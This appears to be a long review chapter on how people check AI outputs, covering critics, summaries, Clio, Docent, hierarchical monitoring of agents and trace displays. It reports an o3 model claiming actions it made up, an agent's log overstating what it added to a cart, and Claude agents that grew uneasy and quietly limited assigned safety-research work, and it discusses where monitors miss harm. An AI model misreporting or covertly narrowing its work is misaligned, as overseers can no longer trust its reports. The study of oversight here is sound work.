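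The combined formula suggests that developers who started from GPT-4's comments overlooked most of the problems GPT-4 missed. With *c* at 0.42 and *a* at 0.89, accepted flags account for 37 of the 50 percentage points. The other 13 points must come from the 58% of problems that GPT-4 missed, so *u* is about 0.22. If developers had found half of those problems, the same share they found of all problems when working alone, *D* would have been 0.66. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians and because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But it fits the other evidence that developers' attention narrowed. Those who started from GPT-4's comments mostly commented on the same lines as GPT-4, while those working alone spread their comments over more of the code.

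The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect real effects. Still, even a perfect list showed no sign of saving time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With the perfect list, they took about a third longer on average and found twice as many problems, which is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after developers have finished their own review. That would protect *u*, but it wouldn't make the review faster.

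Today's critics are much stronger than GPT-4, so *c* would now be higher. *u* might not be, because a developer who has learned that a critic finds most bugs has more reason to stop after checking its list.

Two larger workplace trials support the finding about time, though they tested other kinds of help. In an experiment that began in July 2023, a company gave about half of its developers AutoCommenter, a tool that posts automated comments on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in the total length of reviews or the time developers spent on them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of AI-written corrections. When reviewers could see the corrections, they spent 5.5% longer on each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code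 as well as their colleague's. The increase disappeared when the tool hid the corrections until the reviewer opened them.

### When the reviewer already knows the AI's answer

A reviewer who has seen an AI's answer may look for reasons to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem. Each question had two possible answers. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants could rely on what they already knew. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, but the researchers told participants only that it was usually right.

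In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half also read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. This list was the closest thing to a critic in the experiments, although it contained questions about the answer rather than reported errors.

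| What people had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the AI | 69% |
| Conversation, plus arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The AI's answer and their own research | 74% |
| The same, plus the AI's list of points to check | 73% |
| Their own research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 75% |

No group was more accurate than a person who accepted every answer unread would have been, even in the second experiment, where participants were paid to research each question for 20 minutes. Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. The list of points to check made no significant difference overall, and in the first wave of participants it slightly reduced accuracy, from 74% to 72%.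 This was partly due to the quality of the list, as experts thought that only about 40% of its points were likely to help a layperson.

Showing people both arguments amounts to a short *debate*, a method in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. At about 7 minutes per question, the arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Seeing opposing AI outputs also didn't help the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues.

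In earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), judges did better with debate than with a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Trusting that AI blindly gives 50% accuracy, so it is much easier to beat than an assistant that is right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than with a modern AI that argued for the answer it chose.

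In the first experiment, each participant faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly in earlier testing, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. In 20 of those cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, or pieced the answer together by asking about it in different ways. Catching contradictions is useful, but it won't work on an AI whose mistakes are consistent. Numeracy scores were only weakly related to accuracy, and the chance of a bonus made no difference.

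In the second experiment, the top two of the ten people who worked without AI got 89.6% and 87.5% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two others who worked without AI scored only 50% and 58.3%. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's own score of 75%. If so, showing reviewers the AI's conclusion before they start would do the most harm in organisations whose reviewers are unusually good.

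### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines how much a better critic would help, compared with a better reviewer, in the American food-benefit programme SNAP. From October 2027, states where errors affect 6% or more of the money paid out will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. One way to reduce errors is to have experienced staff check cases before payment.

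Chohlas-Wood simulated both the AI and the reviewers, using payment errors from real government audits, and chose the success rates himself. In his main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a case file, and 80% of its flags point to real errors. A reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Without a flag, she takes 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

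He compares three ways to use staff time in the 27 states (counting the District of Columbia) that start at or above 6%. Checking only the AI's flags brings 19 of them below the limit. Checking the cases that a statistical model considers riskiest, a form of routing, does so for 25. Checking the flags first and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases does so for 26. In states where both routing alone and this combination succeed, routing alone typically takes about seven times as much staff time.

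| States brought below 6% | Flags only | Flags, then riskiest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewer corrects 60% of real flags | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewer corrects 100% | 21 | 27 |

If reviewers check only flagged cases, the combined formula reduces to *D* = *c* × *a*. When both the critic's rate (*c*) and the reviewer's rate (*a*) start at 0.8, a fall to 0.6 in either one lowers *D* by the same amount. If reviewers also check unflagged cases, they may still find an error that the AI misses. But an error that the AI flags and the reviewer fails to correct will remain, because flagged cases are not searched further.

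The results depend more heavily on which errors the AI can spot. The main scenario assumes that it can spot a wage that someone typed in wrongly but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. Checking only the flags works in 14 of the 27 states if the AI can spot a narrower range of errors than this, and in all 27 if it can spot a broader range. If people's ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, instead of the 50% assumed in the main scenario, the combination's cost advantage shrinks, and routing alone costs 2.8 times as much as the combination.

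Chohlas-Wood never varies the share of flags that are real. Halving it from 80% to 40% would double the number of flags for the same number of real errors, which should take about as much time to review as doubling the time per flag. When he tested doubling the time per flag, the advantage over routing fell from about seven times to 4.2 times. But the simulated reviewer corrects 80% of the real flags no matter how many false ones she has just dismissed, while a human reviewer might start dismissing every flag.

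## Summaries of long outputs and of many outputs

A summary reduces how much a reviewer has to read. A critic shows her where to look, but she still has to read the output to catch what the critic missed. A summary can shorten one long output, such as a report or the *trace* of an agent's work (the record of its steps, reasoning text and tool calls). It can also group thousands of outputs, so that she scans the groups and opens a few examples.

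Agents make both kinds of summary attractive. A single trace can run to hundreds of thousands of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that AI models process, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent*, a post introducing a tool for examining traces. That is longer than many novels, and a company may produce thousands of traces a day.

### Checking a book through summaries of its parts

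OpenAI researchers tried the first use on actual novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which meant that people had to judge its summaries. But reading one book took a person over 12 hours on average. So the team broke the task into steps small enough to judge separately:

1. A program splits the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words.
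2. The model summarises each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book, typically after four rounds.

Each round of summarizing usually makes the text five to ten times shorter. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

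A person can judge any single step without knowing the rest of the book. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two candidate summaries of it took about 1.5 minutes. Reading a whole book and summarizing it took more than 50 times as long as judging one such step. This doesn't mean people could check 50 times as many books, because each book contains many passages, and just reading 200 of them at 2.5 minutes each takes over eight hours. The team saved time because people judged only a sample of the steps, which was enough to train the model. Verifying every step behind one particular summary would save little time compared with reading the book.

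Judging the steps separately also misses some errors. The reviewers compared each summary only with the text the model was given at that step. If a lower summary was wrong, an accurate summary of it still looked correct. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal, and a reviewer reading only the same passage could easily agree.

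Errors of this kind added up. People who had read the books gave the final summaries lower ratings than any of the individual steps received. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

A small test in the same paper suggests why such gaps appear. Wu and colleagues searched the model's summaries for answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts. Ordinary summaries were enough to answer 10 questions correctly. Including the question at every step of the summarising raised the number to 29. Both figures are probably too low, because many questions seemed to belong to a different text. The models are also long outdated. But a current model still has to leave out most of a long text, and it can't predict which details a reviewer will need unless she has specified them.

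### What a reader of summaries can't catch

Suppose an agent moves a customer database to a new system, and its trace contains a warning that 40 records failed to copy. A reviewer who reads only the summary can notice the problem only if the summary mentions the warning. Otherwise, the summary looks the same as one for a run with no errors, however carefully she reads it.

Let *r* be the share of errors whose sign survives in the summary, and *s* the share of those that she then recognises. If she reads only summaries,

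detection rate ≤ *r* × *s*

Training, rest and better pay can raise *s*, but even a perfect reader can't exceed *r*. Opening the original whenever a summary looks suspicious helps the reader dismiss false alarms, but it doesn't raise this limit, because she never opens the outputs whose summaries look clean.

To get past the limit, she has to open some originals whatever their summaries look like. If she opens a random share *k* and recognises a share *d* of the errors in the originals, her detection rate becomes

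(1 − *k*) × *r* × *s* + *k* × *d*

In the table, 5% of outputs are faulty. An original takes 20 minutes to read and a summary takes 2 minutes. In every row but the last, 60% of errors leave a sign in the summary. The reviewer recognises 70% of errors when reading originals, and 80% of the errors that leave a sign when reading summaries.

| Invented example | Minutes per output | Outputs per hour | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
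|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every original | 20 | 3 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Reads only summaries | 2 | 30 | 0.48 | 26 |
| Summaries, plus 10% of originals | 4 | 15 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Summaries, plus 55% of originals | 13 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Only summaries, but 75% of signs survive | 2 | 30 | 0.60 | 20 |

If the limit on escaped errors is 3%, she can reliably check ten times as many outputs with summaries as without them. If the limit is 2%, summaries alone miss too many errors, so she would have to open more than half of the originals and would be only about one and a half times as fast as without summaries. With better summaries, she could meet the 2% limit and keep the tenfold gain. If the limit is 1.5%, she has to read every original.

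Opening a random 10% halves her speed and catches hardly any more errors. It is mainly useful as an audit, like the one described earlier for outputs that nobody reads, because it shows which errors the summaries hide. At 3.5 errors per 100 originals, collecting 30 errors would take her about 860 originals and nearly 290 hours. It is much faster to plant a known error in each of 30 originals, have the AI summarise them, and check whether each summary shows the error. At 2 minutes per summary, this takes an hour and gives a rough estimate of *r*, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones.

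Summarizing summaries makes the problem worse. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping a sign, the sign has only a 66% chance of remaining after the four rounds that OpenAI used for books. In practice, the chance of keeping it probably falls with each round, since a detail important enough to include in the summary of a page may not be important enough for the summary of a chapter.

### Summaries and highlighting in legal work

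In the early 2022 experiment mentioned earlier, highlighting saved law students 30% of their time, while summaries alone saved none. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 students to read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the complaint, and others saw both or neither. Words that had more influence on the model's summary were shaded darker.

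Students with only highlighting took 941 seconds on average, and those without AI took 1,338. Students with both highlighting and a summary saved some time, but less than those with highlighting alone. All four groups answered 85% to 88% of the factual questions correctly, and the researchers found no sign that either kind of help changed students' judgements or effort.

The summaries were unlikely to help because the questions concerned details, such as the state in which a company had an address for service, while the summary gave the gist of the case in one sentence. For questions like that, *r* was close to zero. The students always had the complaint on the same screen, so they could ignore the summary without losing accuracy. The study also didn't test the effect of bad summaries, because the team used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish.

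It is less clear why highlighting saved time. In a parallel study of the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting didn't change how the students divided their reading time between the sections of a complaint. This is some evidence against the obvious explanation, that the shading marked the answers.

An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues (2021) comes closer to checking AI outputs. As Nielsen and colleagues describe it, two legally trained employees reviewed AI-written summaries of complaints. The same kind of shading cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, which would let them review about 1.8 times as many. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary didn't save time. But only two people took part, and the study didn't measure how many mistakes they let through. The reviewers also said the shading made them trust the summaries more, so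 they may have saved time partly by checking less.

In a 2025 experiment with 127 law students, reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), two AI tools using newer models improved the quality of work on four of six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. The researchers contrasted this with earlier studies, which had found little gain in quality. The students used the tools for legal work in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of summaries. Worledge and colleagues' court assistant, which linked each recommendation to quotes in the file, is a closer successor to the highlighting.

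A summary can help people understand a document if it contains what they need. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), members of the public who read GPT-written summaries of US Supreme Court opinions correctly identified the direction of the decision about 80% of the time, an 11% increase over those who read summaries by human experts. Any decent summary of a case will include its outcome, but a reviewer checking for errors is often looking for something less prominent.

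Lawyers are divided on whether they want summaries. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about a tool that keeps the full text but fades the less important words. Four preferred AI-written summaries, partly because a summary adds interpretation. Others stressed that a tool has to preserve fine detail. Fading has the advantage of keeping signs of an error on the page, but a reader who skips the faded words will miss any signs among them.

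Tools can also protect against omissions by listing them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an interface built around a bank of "nuggets", short facts from a witness's testimony. The interface marks the passages that support the summary and lists the nuggets that the summary lacks. If this works, it raises *r* without making anyone reread the testimony. But it can't reveal an omitted fact that is also missing from the bank, as would happen if an AI overlooked the same fact when building the bank and when writing the summary.

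### Grouping thousands of outputs

With thousands of outputs, even reading a short summary of each takes too long. Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, sorts them into groups first. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. An AI model describes each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user set.
2. A program turns the descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning and groups those that are close together.
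3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. An analyst explores the groups on a map, and can colour or sort them by features such as size, growth or a safety score.

For ordinary research, Clio hides individual conversations and drops very small groups to protect users' privacy. For safety investigations, it keeps the small groups, and a few authorised staff can open the conversations in a suspicious group. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Reading them at one minute each would take a person almost 1,700 hours.

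Grouping outputs can expose problems that even careful reading of each one would miss. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the repetition was a sign of abuse. When staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it.

A faulty output is harder to find when it is grouped with sound ones. If 10 outputs in a group of 500 are faulty and a reviewer opens five at random, her chance of seeing at least one faulty output is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the tool had put the ten faulty outputs in their own group, she would need to open only one. The benefit of grouping therefore depends on whether it separates faulty outputs from sound ones. Grouping by topic does this when abusers all ask for the same thing, but it would spread factual mistakes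 and silent defects across groups, because they can occur in any topic.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets users group agent runs by fault. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a method in which a model first answers a question about each run, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A second step groups the answers by cause. Transluce also suggests splitting the groups repeatedly until a developer can see what to fix in each. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool can finish with a report that cites every run behind each claim, so a reviewer can open the originals.

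One investigation with Docent examined why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents Transluce's work, reports that the newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts and the older one on 29%, which accounted for the drop. This case suits grouping because the problem was common and, once somebody suspects time-outs, a program can count them without relying on an AI's judgement. Docent has also revealed behaviour that nobody would have thought to search for. *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent* reports that GPT-4o began to produce nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures at one task.

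Inspect Scout works in a similar way to the first step in Docent. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as a set of *scanners* that each look for one thing and can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. One scanner finds cases where a model refused a task it was able to do. Another looks for signs that a model recognised it was being tested.

Asking a specific question should raise *r* for that kind of error, as it did in OpenAI's test with the 100 questions, but it doesn't help catch errors that nobody asked about. Anthropic's second monitoring system is meant to cover both. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system monitors Claude's use of computers, where a click on a website could be routine testing or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. One model call reduces each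 interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. Another reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm and cites representative interactions.

The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is overtly harmful. The broader instruction led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. Apart from activity by people Anthropic knew were testing the system, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

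### How much do the summaries leave out?

Sumers and colleagues measured omissions, at least in the first layer of summaries. Staff compared summaries of computer-use interactions with the originals and graded them on a four-point scale. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, so current models may do better.

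The 98% is encouraging, but it is a share of all summaries, whereas *r* concerns only the interactions where something was wrong. Like plain accuracy, it can be high even if the summariser leaves out most of the harm, because harmful interactions are rare. The graded sample probably contained more of them than usual, since it included interactions from staff who were deliberately testing the system. Still, separate figures for harmful and harmless interactions would be more informative, because a user with something to hide may phrase requests so that they sound routine in a summary.

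The second layer had a weaker check. Reviewers first read the report on a user. If it suggested a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which is a good way to find false alarms. The team then compared the system's harm ratings with the reviewers' judgements. But when a report suggested no violation, the procedure gave reviewers no reason to open any interactions, so if the report had left out a harm, the system's "harmless" rating could be counted as correct.

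The published tests of Clio don't determine *r* either. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category for 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that it describes topics well, but doesn't show whether its descriptions would preserve one alarming request in a long conversation. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for conversations that Anthropic's other safety filters had missed. The filters had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, the team relied on scores from Claude to decide which conversations were concerning, so they couldn't find anything that both Claude and the filters overlooked. They state that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

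The same difficulty affects a much larger search by Anthropic this year. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a report by the company, explains that a filter for biological risks had failed to run on conversations with paid contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The failure involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 then scanned the stored conversations. Staff read 62 that it had flagged as high risk, not counting deliberate tests, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. The scan made a review possible, since nobody could have read 133 million conversations. But as with routing, reading only the flagged conversations can't show how many dangerous ones the scan missed.

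An agent's report of its own work is also a summary, written by the system under review, and it can include actions the agent never took. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation into the tendency of OpenAI's o3 model to claim actions that it had made up. A reviewer who reads only such a report would miss the error and see false evidence that a step was completed, whereas the trace would show no such step.

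Agents can also leave out something important, as Anthropic's report illustrates. As part of legitimate safety research, several Claude agents were searching for training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent grew uneasy about the task, decided only to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The researchers mostly followed automatic scores, summaries and the data the agents produced, all of which looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

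The agents had written the decision in the notebook in plain language, where anyone could have read it earlier. Checking a few random pages each day might have cut the three days to one. This would not have worked if the agents had not written down their reasons, and slow progress would have been the only clue.

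## Displays of what an agent did

A full trace contains what a summary leaves out, but it is usually too long to read. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) used 3,973 traces of coding agents fixing bugs. The average trace had about three million characters, which would take a person more than 30 hours to read, although a few agents with very long logs raise the average.

A display keeps the whole trace and lets the reviewer start from an overview and open only the steps she wants to examine. Current displays seem to help people find a particular step, but there is much less evidence that they help people recognise a faulty one.

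### From an overview to a single step

*Observability* is how well people can tell from a system's records what it did. The software that runs an agent logs the text the model writes before it acts, the tool it calls, the inputs it gives the tool and the result. Many systems also store screenshots, the files the agent read or changed, and the time and tokens each call used. The entries include times and identifiers, so a display can link a sentence such as "added the pizza to the cart" to the screenshot from that moment.

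Reviewers need different views of the same log to answer different questions. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface of the same name, developed at ETH Zürich, that has four views. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. A timeline shows how long each activity took, a console shows the commands and code, and a debugging log lists every call to the model. A separate tab previews the files. A reviewer who wonders why a run took three hours could find the longest block on the timeline, then look up the command in the console.

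Graphectory Viewer turns a coding agent's trace into a map:

1. A program splits the agent's commands into separate actions and converts them to a common format.
2. It labels most actions as looking for the problem, changing the code or checking the change. The label depends on the context. Running the tests before an edit can count as looking for the problem, and running them afterwards as checking.
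3. It merges repeated actions into one node, which keeps a link to every step where the action occurred.
4. It draws arrows between the nodes in the order the agent worked.

Clicking a node opens the original step, with the model's reasoning, its action and the result. A panel next to the map shows which files the agent viewed or edited, and when. The average trace has 35,664 lines, but the average map has about 35 nodes.

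One of the maps shows an agent fixing a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, searched for the cause, edited the code, ran the script again and submitted its work. A reviewer can see within seconds that the agent checked its fix, but she has to open the node and read the script to find out whether the check was a good one.

### Why a complete trace is hard to check

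*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its display shows the plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

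In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, because the aquarium's website shows residents' prices only to visitors who tick a box. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

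The trace of such a run consists mostly of sensible steps, such as searching for the aquarium, opening a page, reading a price and multiplying. The estimated price is one line among them, and it leads to a believable total. The residency assumption is even harder to spot because the agent never took a step that a reviewer could question, and even a complete trace doesn't show the steps an agent missed. The only sign of the assumption might be an empty box in a screenshot. The same problem affected another task, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most failed attempts, the agent saw the heading of the appetiser section but didn't scroll down to the recipes.

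The text of a trace can also be false. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The browser showed only two. A user could catch this error only by comparing the log with the page.

In some of these failures, participants noticed the problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as they saw the results, so a list of requirements from the start of a run may be out of date by the end.

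### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of a finished run. The *flowchart* shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots. The *specification* lists the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent met. It also lists the assumptions the agent made. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

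Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. They could also always open the full trace. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
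| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

At these speeds, a reviewer would check about seven answers an hour with the list and nine with either of the other displays. The times include thinking aloud, so the real pace might be faster.

The paper gives no intervals for these percentages. If the 23 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the list. These intervals overlap, and the uncertainty is probably greater than they suggest because most people made two of the judgements behind each percentage. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the flowchart may have been harder to spot.

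The list may also have scored higher partly because it explained so little about the process that people had to check the full trace themselves. They went back to the trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant complained that the list left the context "very torn apart". Going back to the trace would also account for some of the extra time.

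### When the process looks reasonable

The second study's clearest result is why people said they accepted wrong answers. Six of the 12 wrote or said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Four cited the supporting evidence, including one who saw evidence for every criterion they could think of.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people treat a reasonable process as grounds for believing the result, and that displays that emphasise the process encourage this. In the aquarium task, the plan is to find the prices, add them up and compare the totals. The plan is good even if the agent makes up the youth price instead of reading it from the website, and a flowchart that shows the plan clearly doesn't show which the agent did.

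A process that looks reasonable is some evidence that the answer is correct, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 80% of the wrong ones (invented numbers). A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should raise her estimate that the answer is correct from 50% to only about 54%. As agents get better at planning, a larger share of their wrong answers will come from sensible plans, and this evidence will become weaker.

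Leaving the process out isn't a good solution either, because participants also used it to catch errors. One noticed that no step checked whether a review's author had a child, although the task required this. An overview can reveal that a step is missing, but not that the agent carried one out badly.

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who delegate work to agents, with runs lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan but later found an error in its code that affected the result. Another found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third caught a single wrong condition in the code that had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

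### More confidence, the same detection rate

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of the list without losing the context. They placed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it.

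Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a copy of the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

The last column gives Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

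| | Standard display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

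The small rise in accuracy came from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24 (54%).

The time saving came mainly from the wrong answers that people recognised. When people accepted a correct answer, they took 208 seconds with the standard display and 211 with the new one. In a workplace where nearly all outputs are correct, a reviewer would therefore save almost no time, and the new display wouldn't increase the number of outputs she can reliably check.

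The change in confidence could do some harm. With the standard display, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). An organisation could have used low confidence to decide which answers needed a second reviewer. With the new display, confidence was about the same in both cases (4.82 and 4.71), so it could no longer be used to tell missed errors from correct answers.

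The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account in its trace, so the display showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. A tick is a kind of verdict, and in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdicts but not when they saw only its quotes.

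### What twelve people can show

The interval for accuracy includes a moderate loss as well as a large gain, so the study can't show that the new display made no difference. The interval for the time taken to find an error also includes zero. Of the nine effects in the paper, only the rise in confidence on missed errors has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. That effect is also based on 11 missed errors per display, some of them from the same people.

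Settling the question would require a much larger experiment. Researchers would need around 300 judgements of wrong answers with each display, rather than the 24 in this study, to have a good chance of identifying a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 65%.

A dozen people are still enough to expose a common problem. The participants had experience with agents, and they had the full trace, a web browser and several minutes per answer, yet they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The interviews and written reasons also help expose problems, and a designer can respond to a misunderstanding they reveal without knowing exactly how common it is.

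The results might not carry over to ordinary use. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. On the other hand, half of the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A real product would also have to generate its requirements and links automatically, and it would probably make mistakes that the researchers avoided.

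### Finding a fact and judging the work

Studies of other displays report much larger benefits, but they measured something else. Zhao and colleagues showed eight people two long runs, one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard, and asked them questions such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although a single score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

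People could therefore look up about 1.6 times as many facts per hour. The quiz included directions on where to look in each interface, and it didn't require people to decide whether the agent had done its job properly.

The study of Graphectory Viewer was also a search test. Jyu and colleagues gave five people sets of 25 traces and ten minutes to complete five tasks, such as finding a trace in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with a command-line viewer and 21 with the map. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped them with the map. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may favour visual search. A short program could find most of these traces without any display, by counting repetitions or measuring the length of a text.

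Atlas comes closer to addressing the question of judgement. It displays an agent's long research run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Each branch shows a direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reason the agent gave. Users can also arrange the run's papers, hypotheses and experiments in six ways, including a table and a timeline, and trace each item back to the step that produced it.

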